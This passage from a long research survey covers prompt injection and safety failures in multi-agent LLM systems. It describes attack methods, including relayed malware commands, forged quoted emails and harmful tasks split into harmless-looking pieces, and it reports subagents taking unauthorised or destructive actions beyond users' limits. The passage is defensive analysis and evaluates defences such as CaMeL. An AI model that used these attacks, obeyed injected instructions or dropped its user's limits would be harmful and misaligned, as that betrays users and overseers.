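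These experiments used default settings on models from 2024, with ten runs per variant, and the researchers didn't test any defences, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism remains relevant because orchestrators still have to rely on reports from their subagents.

### The same command by three routes

A model that rejects a command from a user or a document might accept it from another agent, if it trusts other agents more. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent with command-line access, and the attacker tried to make the agent install malware. The command came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had retrieved the document and passed the command on.

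Of the 18 models, 17 installed the malware when the command came from the user, 15 when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 100% figure makes it look. The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 attempts, so the figures do not show how often each route worked. Only three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4) resisted one of the other routes but obeyed another agent. A better comparison uses the most effective wording for each route, which had success rates of 78% from a document and 100% from another agent.

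The routes differed in more than the sender. When the command came from users and documents, it was surrounded by manipulative text, such as demands to act immediately without asking for confirmation. The relaying agent dropped this text and sent the bare command to an agent whose only job was to carry out what it received. That agent may have obeyed because the command came from another agent, because its job was to carry out commands, or because the manipulative text was gone. Having a user send the same bare command could have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include that test.

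In a follow-up with three of the models, the agents had only a tool for checking whether another computer responds. The attack still worked when it came from a user or a document, because the models passed the attacker's extra commands to the tool along with the address. It failed when it came from another agent, because the receiving model extracted the address and ignored the rest. When the tool was replaced with a file-search tool that can also run commands, attacks from another agent worked against all three models. This suggests that the receiving agent's tools mattered at least as much as which sources it trusted.

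### Where the text appears

Models are also more likely to follow planted text in some places than in others. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting identical text in different parts of an agent's surroundings. The study covered eight agents doing coding, office work and general tool use, running on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, so that attacks the agent never saw were not recorded as failures.

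GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions 2.6 times as often in a project's README or TODO file as in its code or data files, probably because README and TODO files normally contain advice about what to do. For the two attack goals that worked best, the success rate was 79% to 86% in the README and 11% to 30% in code and data files. For the other five goals, it never exceeded 17% in any of these files. In office work, where success rates were much lower, GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to text in GitHub and Slack than in Confluence or Jira, two tools for documentation and project tracking. GPT-4o was most susceptible to text in web pages and reviews. Builders therefore can't assume that the most dangerous places for one model are the most dangerous for another.

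A message from a colleague is more like a TODO file than a data file, because colleagues usually write to say what needs doing. If the pattern extends to messages between agents, the second agent in a chain receives the planted text in one of the places where an agent is most likely to act on it.

The researchers also found that when attacks failed, GPT-5.4 ignored the planted text in 67% of cases and explicitly rejected it in the other 33%, while GPT-4o ignored it in 81% and rejected it in fewer than 1%. Ignoring an injection protects the agent that reads it, but in a chain, reporting it is much better, because an agent that ignores the planted text may still forward the document to another agent without a warning.

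### Google's repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report published by Pillar Security on 3 August, describes what it calls the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in production. The case involved the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit that many teams use to build their own agents.

Antipov (2026) gives the details in *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"), an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The repository had a public agent that read bug reports and code changes submitted by anyone, and a more powerful agent reserved for the project's maintainers. A comment could start the second agent only if it came from a trusted member. But the public agent posted its comments with a member's access token, so GitHub treated them as that member's. An outsider could therefore plant text in a proposed change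 that got the public agent to post a comment calling the second agent, which would then act on the outsider's instructions.

In a summary for the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin says that the public agent's weakness at first looked "almost boring" because an attacker could only make it post text as comments. It became serious only because another agent read those comments as commands.

The researchers showed that an attacker could steal a token with permission to modify proposed changes. As Google pointed out, the attacker would still have needed a human maintainer to accept the malicious code, since nothing merged automatically. But the attack could also have left that maintainer a misleading record, in which a person seemed to have requested a review and the second agent seemed to have approved the code. Google fixed the repository and credited the researcher, but paid no bounty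 because, it said, the attack depended on social engineering.

According to Antipov, Pillar's researchers think a separate account for the public agent would have prevented most of the attack. Google had already separated the agents and restricted which accounts could call the powerful one. But the public agent was using a trusted person's account to repeat what strangers told it, so, like Hardy's compiler, it acted on one party's instructions with another party's authority.

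*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, October 2026) reports a related demonstration by the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin. An injected instruction entered through one component and passed to others as a routine work request, although every component was formally doing its normal job. The article recommends treating other agents' messages as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions.

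### Four defences inside the system

Paul and Nandy measured how well defences between agents work. Their test system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator, a compliance checker and four others that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data and wrote the output. They identified 14 attack routes, wrote 50 attacks for each and counted how often an agent acted outside its permitted scope. When the agents' only defence was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests, the attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time.

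They then added four defences. The first signs every message cryptographically and attaches a record of which agents contributed to it. The second, sanitising, checks each message's format and length and runs a classifier to detect instructions. The third gives each agent access only to the tools its role needs, and the infrastructure enforces this limit regardless of what the agent outputs. The fourth monitors the traffic for unusual patterns, such as a message to an agent that would not normally receive one. The table shows success rates by route type.

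| Route | Written instructions only | Best single defence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 8.4% (sanitising) | 3.8% |
| Output of a tool | 43% | 9.5% (sanitising) | 4.6% |
| Another agent's message | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (traffic monitoring) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that all four together cut the overall rate to 4.2%. Their figures for the 14 routes average 3.2%, so there seems to be a mistake somewhere, though it doesn't affect the conclusion that the combination helped greatly.

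The result for signing is harder to accept, because a signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reasons for sending it were sound. If the shop's chat model acts on a planted sentence and requests a refund, it will sign that request as usual, and the executor will find the signature valid. In Google's repository, the public agent's comments had valid credentials too. Signing should stop an outsider from forging another agent's message, but it supposedly also stops a compromised agent from putting instructions into its own output. The record of contributors might help there if the receiver uses it to distrust anything that came from a web page. Paul and Nandy do not report how much of the improvement came from that record.

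By contrast, restricting tools did not lower the 31% success rate of attacks through other agents' messages, presumably because an agent can misbehave with the tools it is supposed to have. But it stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, and would do so even if the attacker fully controlled the agent.

Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three rates for each route. The figures without defences are therefore close to a worst case for models that are now well out of date. The figures with defences are probably too optimistic, because the attacks were a fixed set and nobody rewrote them to get past the defences. The sanitiser's classifier also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and the chance of at least one false flag would be higher across a workflow that sends 15 of them.

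### Training models to rank their instructions

These defences work outside the model, but developers also try to train the model itself to give instructions different weight depending on their source. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 and called it the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, which rank above any in a tool's output. In training, the model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict. Triedman and colleagues listed the hierarchy among the existing defences that might stop their attack, but did not test it.

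OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to tool outputs, quoted text or attached files, so a model should treat instructions in them as information. Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, applies the same principle to documents, search results and AI agents that are not among Claude's principals (the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow). When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user and should treat what they send back as information. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved.

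That last rule fits the shop well. The executor should treat the chat model's statement that the carrier confirmed the loss as a report, and check it before making any payment that depends on it.

However, the ranking can fail to stop an attack when messages travel both up and down. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the false error went up to the orchestrator as information, and was handled as information, as the rules require. The orchestrator treated it as true and sent an instruction down to another agent. Because that instruction came from the agent's legitimate superior, the ranking gave the agent no reason to refuse it. The orchestrator's mistake was accepting false information, which a ranking of instructions does not address.

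Training seems to have worked well against familiar attacks. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried 150 of their emails with false permissions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it sent an unauthorised reply in only one case (0.67%). Guo and colleagues tried three standard injection templates on GPT-5.4 in 30 situations, and none succeeded.

Models resisted much less when the attack was new or could change. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections against GPT-4o. Without further training, its injections succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of the same 30 situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had another copy of Sonnet 4.6 write the emails and revise them after each failure. With up to three series of 15 attempts, it got the target to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email worked in 61.4%. The emails that worked on Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on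 GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). *The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a medical setting, where an attacker who could rewrite its text up to five times succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without a defence and 27% to 35% with one. A team of agents was about as vulnerable there as a single model.

The most effective technique in the email experiment was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. Sonnet 4.6 had correctly attributed the original email's claim of permission to a third party, but when the same claim appeared in a forged quotation, the model described it as something the user had explicitly said. Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a speaker more from style than from labels may explain why this works.

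Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at judging what it has permission to do. Meta's SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist them. When the user had asked only for a summary of an email, SecAlign wrongly sent a reply in more than 85% of cases, compared with about half for ordinary Llama. Each model's rate was almost the same whether or not the email falsely claimed permission, so the errors mainly came from ignoring the limits of the user's request. SecAlign was also worse at reporting injections when instructed to do so. It flagged 55% of a set of human-written ones, compared with 90% for ordinary Llama, though neither model acted on them.

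### Whether training could ever be enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training can't solve the whole problem. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that the same flow of information can be proper or improper depending on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what it contains and the terms on which it is shared. They apply this theory to actions. For example, an email asking for a travel refund may say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if that is true but not if it is false. The text is the same in both cases, so separating instructions from data does not help.

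Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. The action is right in the first but wrong in the second, where an attacker has produced the information. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts given this information. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so *p* is the same in both. It wrongly acts in the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same information is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

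The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist. They exist only if the right action depends on a claim from outside, an attacker can make a false claim look exactly like a true one, and the agent cannot check the claim before it acts.

The first is often true, but it depends partly on the design. A shop has to consider customers' claims about missing parcels, but an assistant that summarises email does not have to send any. Designs such as CaMeL avoid the problem by preventing untrusted text from determining the system's actions, but this rules out some tasks that depend on what the text says.

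The email experiment partly supports the second requirement. The attacker produced forgeries that four leading models accepted, without addressing the models directly or telling them to ignore their instructions. But their acceptance doesn't prove that the forgeries were undetectable. Sonnet 4.6 could have noticed that the user's supposed words appeared only inside a stranger's email. The 96.7% therefore reflects poor judgement as well as missing information, and better training could improve the judgement.

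The third requirement is the weakest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted check removes the problem, and that they haven't proved that indistinguishable pairs exist in every system. For example, an email assistant could search the user's sent mail for the quoted message, and the shop could ask the carrier. They reply that any set of checks covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new claims. This is plausible for an assistant with access to all of someone's work, but less so for an executor that only issues refunds, because a refund depends on a few facts that the builder can list.

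Even where a pair does exist, the proof doesn't say how much harm follows. It treats a wrongly refused refund and a fraudulent one as equal errors, but their costs differ. Suppose that 2% of messages claiming a carrier's confirmation are false, and that wrongly refusing an honest customer costs the shop $5 in goodwill. For a $100 refund, paying loses an average of 0.02 × $100 = $2 per message, and refusing loses 0.98 × $5 = $4.90, so the shop should pay. For a $1,000 refund, paying loses $20 and refusing still loses $4.90 if the goodwill is worth the same, so it should refuse or have a person check. The shop will sometimes be wrong either way, but it can choose errors it can afford. (An attacker who learns the rule will send more false claims for small refunds, so the 2% would not stay fixed.)

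Some of the failures in the same paper were also easy to reduce. In one test, a colleague's email made two requests. The assistant had permission to carry out one but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrongly sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test involved no attacker, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that many current errors occur because nobody stated the permissions.

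The disagreement is partly about whether prompt injection means only obeying a planted order or also includes believing a planted lie. Recent results give some hope that training can make obeying planted orders rare, at least for attacks that resemble the training examples. But training can't give a model every fact it would need to recognize a lie. Planted lies are closer to deception, and unlike planted orders, they survive when an honest agent restates the message.

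Passing messages between agents makes the conditions of the proof easier to meet. The chat model has access to the web page that supplied the carrier's confirmation, including its unfamiliar address, but the executor receives only the chat model's statement. The carrier's real page and a fake one may look different to the chat model and still lead it to send the executor the same sentence. Unless the executor has its own records to check, it will face more situations that it can't tell apart than the chat model does.

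## What an executor cannot see when a task is divided

An executor can also do harm without anyone persuading it or planting an instruction. Suppose a thief who has got into a customer's account asks the shop's chat model to change the email address, report a parcel missing and send the refund as a gift card. Anyone who read the whole request might suspect theft. But if the chat model passes on the steps one at a time, the executor receives only a routine instruction to refund an order to a gift card.

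### The same tasks, whole and in pieces

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured how often dividing a task has this effect. They gave 13 arrangements of agents three sets of harmful tasks written for single agents: 100 for a web browser (such as sending a phishing email), 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 misuses of a desktop computer. In most arrangements, an orchestrator received the user's full request and instructed one or more executors. Some executors had a narrow job, such as clicking or filling in forms, and their context held only the orchestrator's latest instruction. None of the prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

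The researchers recorded whether each attempt ended with an agent refusing during planning, an agent refusing during execution, the system taking some harmful actions without finishing, or the system completing the task. The table gives the main results for GPT-4o, in percent.

| Arrangement | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: completed | Code: refused in planning | Code: completed | Desktop: completed |
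|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75 | 10 | 84 | 9 | 5 |
| One executor, general plan | 94 | 5 | 53 | 14 | 2 |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90 | 5 | 48 | 23 | 5 |
| One executor, one action at a time | 82 | 3 | 38 | 25 | 2 |
| Two specialists | 40 | 38 | 14 | 26 | 5 |
| Three specialists | 43 | 27 | 14 | 24 | 7 |
| Four specialists | 45 | 31 | 26 | 18 | 9 |

In the browser, adding one executor made the system somewhat safer than a single agent, but dividing the controls among specialists roughly tripled the rate of completed harmful tasks. The specialists did slightly better on ordinary browser tasks (95% to 98%, against 93% for the single agent), so testing only ordinary tasks would not have revealed the danger.

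In the code tasks, even one executor raised the completion rate. The desktop results are weak evidence, because 5% and 9% of 44 tasks are only two and four tasks, and GPT-4o also failed nearly all the ordinary desktop tasks.

### Where the refusals went

Hagag and colleagues argue that dividing a task scatters the harmful intent, leaving each specialist with too little of it to recognise. The browser results for the specialists fit this explanation. With two specialists, 60 of the 100 tasks got past planning, and the specialists refused only two of those 60.

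However, the executor's limited context doesn't explain why so many tasks got past planning. The orchestrator had the user's whole request, yet with two specialists it refused only 40% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the single agent. In the arrangement with one action at a time, the executor also had very little context, but the orchestrator refused 82%. Perhaps having to choose the next specialist makes a model less likely to check whether the task should be done at all, but the experiment doesn't test this.

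The code specialists refused more than 40% of the tasks that reached them. An instruction to write part of a program often reveals what the program is for, whereas an instruction to click a button rarely reveals anything. An executor's ability to judge a task for itself therefore depends partly on the kind of action it carries out.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Delegated Misalignment* that some models refuse less when they can delegate. They gave six models 49 hazardous tasks, first alone and then in pairs, where one copy of a model delegated to another that received only the delegated text. Outright refusals by the delegating model fell from 57% to 18% for Qwen3-Max and from 41% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but rose from 59% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek fully carried out 31% of the tasks alone and 78% in pairs, while Claude's rate fell from 20% to 4%.

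The paired figures need careful reading because the delegating models were under pressure to deliver and the single agents were not. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's 78% fell to 47%. The measure also counts a subordinate the same way whether it fully carries out a cleaned-up instruction or a harmful one. That matters for GPT-5, whose rate rose from 22% to 37% even though it passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks.

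DeepSeek passed on the harmful intent in 65% of tasks, so its subordinate often had the evidence it needed and complied anyway. Prompting the subordinate to decline clearly harmful requests lowered the rate only from 78% to 67%. Some executors therefore fail because they defer to whoever instructs them, and more context would not help them much.

### Newer models

Hagag and colleagues found that dividing a task was much less effective against models with stronger safety training. Under every division of roles they tested, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the code tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. By contrast, using two specialists raised Qwen3-VL's completion rate from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. The desktop was a partial exception for GPT-5.4, which completed five of the 44 tasks alone and seven with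 a single executor.

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's refusals in the specialist arrangements came during planning, from the model that had the whole request. A careful orchestrator can evidently protect its executors, but these refusals are little evidence of what the executors would do without one.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), an outside model divided 253 harmful tasks into pieces, and the agent under test received each piece with no memory of the others. Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks came in pieces, the same six refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of tasks. They completed 43% to 68% of the divided tasks, compared with at most 3% of the whole ones.

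Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the pieces harmless, and most of the pieces were harmless on their own. An executor that refused such pieces would also have to refuse much ordinary work. Better safety training therefore can't solve this problem unless the executor also gets more information.

### From a malicious user to a manipulative model

In all these experiments the harmful request came from a user. Hagag and colleagues explicitly excluded prompt injection and hostile agents inside the system, so their completion rates don't predict what happens when the request comes from the chat model. Most of the protection they measured came from the orchestrator refusing. The builder can't count on that refusal if the chat model has been misled or has a goal of its own, because the model that can see the whole task is then the one making the harmful request.

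The executor is in the same position whether a malicious user or a manipulative model is behind the request, because it has the same few words to judge by. Kothamasu and colleagues' results are the better guide, since the outside model that divided their tasks did what a dishonest sender would do. But those were tasks that models are trained to refuse. Granting an undeserved refund is not such a task, so even an executor that saw the customer's whole request might issue the refund unless it checked the shop's records.

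An executor can lack context even when nobody is hiding it. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), users made innocent requests and the danger lay in what the agent came across, such as a phishing email. The researchers picked 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but not as the executor in a team. The model did something harmful in 28% of these tasks when given the user's original instruction again, and in 79% when given the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks instead. When it had to infer the user's aim from the list and work from that aim, the rate was 86%.

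Choosing the tasks this way exaggerates the gap. Still, the model and the starting screen were the same, so the wording of the task made a large difference. Having every step at once did not help, so a list of steps seems to be a poor substitute for the request that produced them.

### Chains, meshes and shared memory

Some arrangements give every agent more information about the overall task. Hagag and colleagues compared the orchestrator with four specialists (a star) with two alternatives. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, agents delegate freely to one another and each can see the goal. GPT-4o completed 31% of the harmful browser tasks in the star, 16% in the chain and 7% in the mesh, as one would expect if knowing the goal helps agents refuse. But the mesh was worse at ordinary browser tasks, completing 81%.

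The ranking changed for code, where the chain completed 42.5% of the harmful tasks, the mesh 21% and the star 17.5%. The chain ran from design to coding, review and then testing. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this familiar sequence made a malicious request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

Letting all the agents read a shared record of one another's actions and reasoning had no consistent effect. In the code tasks, it raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 17.5% to 24% in the star topology but lowered it from 21% to 15% in the mesh topology. In the browser tasks, it raised Llama 70B's rate from 35% to 45% in the star topology. The record can help an agent recognise a harmful pattern, but also complete the task.

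### Limits the user set

Users often attach a limit to a request, as when a manager asks for a batch of payments to be prepared but not issued. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for such a limit losing its force as agents hand work to one another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention in *MasDrift* an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

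Xu and colleagues tested this with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Some actions in each task required the user's approval, but the agents had the tools to take them without it. Across five models, single agents took an unauthorised action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of peers in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors divided the work among executors, did so in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed the permitted work in 97% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the others. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 2.7% to 19.8%.

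The researchers' explanation is that supervisors drop the user's limit when they restate the task, usually at the first handoff. This fits the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost the limit in about 45% of its multi-agent runs. When the executors were also Sol, they seldom acted on the loss, and the hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1% of tasks. Builders have a financial reason to pair a Sol supervisor with executors running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, but those hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, well above the roughly 9% for hierarchies made up entirely of Nano. The strong supervisor therefore made the weak executors more dangerous.

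The explanation fits some of the other models badly. In the deepest hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the language model that judged the transcripts found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 23% and 1%. The judge caught 83% of the losses that human raters had marked in a test sample, so it probably didn't miss enough to account for the difference. In most of these cases, the executor seems to have received the limit and broken it.

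Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. In one, a separate model turned the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and the system checked every call against those rules, whatever the agents had told one another. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. In the other, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. That stopped unauthorised actions altogether, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because agents tightened the rules without knowing what later agents would need.

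### How much to tell the executor

The obvious remedy is to give the executor more context, and even a single agent can benefit from a reminder of the request. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found that image-interpreting models refused fewer harmful requests as they made more tool calls. Simply repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer reduced the failures by a modest 7.6%.

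Anything the executor reads can be used to manipulate it. Smith and colleagues' gatekeepers had the policy, the documents and a full conversation, and false claims still swayed them. An executor that receives only an order number and an amount can't be swayed by a claim that drivers often mark parcels as delivered too early, but it also can't notice that someone changed the account's email address ten minutes ago.

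These aims conflict most when the sender supplies the extra context. In the shop, ordinary code could instead attach the delivery record and a log of recent account changes to each refund request, so the chat model could not reword them. The executor could then connect the new email address with the gift card without receiving any argument for the refund.

Code could also copy the customer's own words to the executor. This would protect the executor from a chat model that distorts the request, but not from a customer who lies or pastes in a forged email. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, the user had the authority to set the limits, so the original request was the right thing to check against. A shop's customer has no authority over refunds, so their message is only evidence of what they asked for.

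How much context an executor needs also depends on the action. For refunds, the builder can keep the channel narrow and look up the few facts that matter. But whether an email or a piece of code is harmful often depends on its purpose, which can't be established from a short list of facts. For such actions, it seems better to judge the request before it is divided. Ding and colleagues varied the size of the subtasks in 80 tasks. The orchestrator refused five tasks when it handed out subtasks of at most two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over each task whole. The executor refused one or two at every size. If the builder doesn't trust the orchestrator, another model has to judge the request, and it needs to receive that request directly from the user.

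## Restricting what can pass between models

A builder can also protect the executor by limiting what the chat model can send it. The executor might receive a form with three fields, or the name of a stored document without its text. These limits can rule out some attacks entirely, whereas filters and training only make them rarer. But the limits also rule out some useful tasks, and they can't ensure that what the chat model sends is true.

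### Variable names instead of text

Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses a privileged model, which has tools and takes its instructions from the user, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content. Because the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment", a controller, which is ordinary software, handles everything that passes between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The email may contain an instruction to delete the mailbox, but only the quarantined model reads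 it, and that model cannot carry it out.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to assign a text to one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in that set and then pass it to the privileged model.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that the user is entirely trustworthy, although users can paste in text that a stranger wrote.

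### When the user is the stranger

A personal assistant can trust its user, who owns the mailbox, but the shop's customers can't authorise refunds. If their messages went to the privileged model, any stranger could give it orders. The shop's chat model and everything it writes should therefore be on the quarantined side, and the privileged side should take instructions only from the shop. For example, the shop could write its refund procedure in advance and let the chat model fill in a few values.

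*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the dual-LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. In the action-selector pattern, one of two that suit untrusted users, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as showing customers a link to their last order, and never reads what the action returns. With this pattern, the shop's chat model could pick "request a refund" from a menu, and the executor would never read the conversation.

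In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's words once it no longer needs them. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to extract a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the system removes the customer's message before the model writes a reply based on the results. Willison (2025) thinks this works if the results can't contain any of the customer's text.

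### A safe plan with a poisoned value

The dual-LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not their details. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) relays an example from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The system then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

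Plan-then-execute, a simpler design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, has a similar weakness. The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An assistant told to email today's schedule to the boss fixes the recipient in advance, so a planted calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can still change the email's contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues propose CaMeL as a remedy. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, ordinary code that inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call. The policy for sending email might accept a trusted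 address and require the user's approval for any other.

In the shop, the policy could require the card number for a refund to come from the original payment record. If a customer's message persuaded the quarantined model to return a different card number, the number's label would show that it came from the conversation, and the interpreter would block the refund.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. If the system asks the user about every unclear case, people go back to clicking "OK" without reading. Policies can also block legitimate work. The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with instructions planted in some of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda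 Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success at the banking tasks.

### Secure agents in an insecure chain

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that running it in every agent does not make a system secure. In their demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. One agent queried the applicant database and another sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

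The orchestrator's planner never received that instruction. But its program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then sent the Slack message and the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in almost any hierarchy of such agents. They assume that a suitable request will make an agent use any of its tools and pass the result of one to another. If an agent that reads untrusted data has another agent below it, some request will make it put the data into the lower agent's instructions. It can also return the data to any agent above it, which may include the data in its next instruction. The proof shows only that some request exposes the system, not that typical requests do.

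Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner is given only the names of the stored values. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model and no policy checks. The table shows attack success rates.

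| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that still worked with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. The two strongest models resisted nearly everything without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection the design adds for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in large public tests. Multi-CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the text.

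The shop's refund request crosses the same kind of boundary. If the chat model's explanation is part of the instruction to the executor, a sentence from a forged tracking page can reach the executor as an order from the chat model. Storing the explanation as a value that the executor's planner can't read prevents this.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software marks data by origin and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent built around this technique. One label records whether a value is trusted, and another records who may read it. Combined data keeps every restriction on its parts, so a text with one untrusted part is untrusted, and if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan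 may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The model's context also has labels. Once an untrusted email enters the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, because any part of the context could have influenced it. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks that only trusted data influenced any consequential action and that information goes only to people allowed to read it.

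These rules block a lot of an ordinary agent's work, since the first email it opens taints everything that follows. FIDES avoids some of this blocking by storing any value that would taint the context and showing the planner only the name of the variable that holds it. The FIDES planner also chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark targeted, so the test confirms that the enforcement works, but not that a builder would know which fields to distrust. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

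| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
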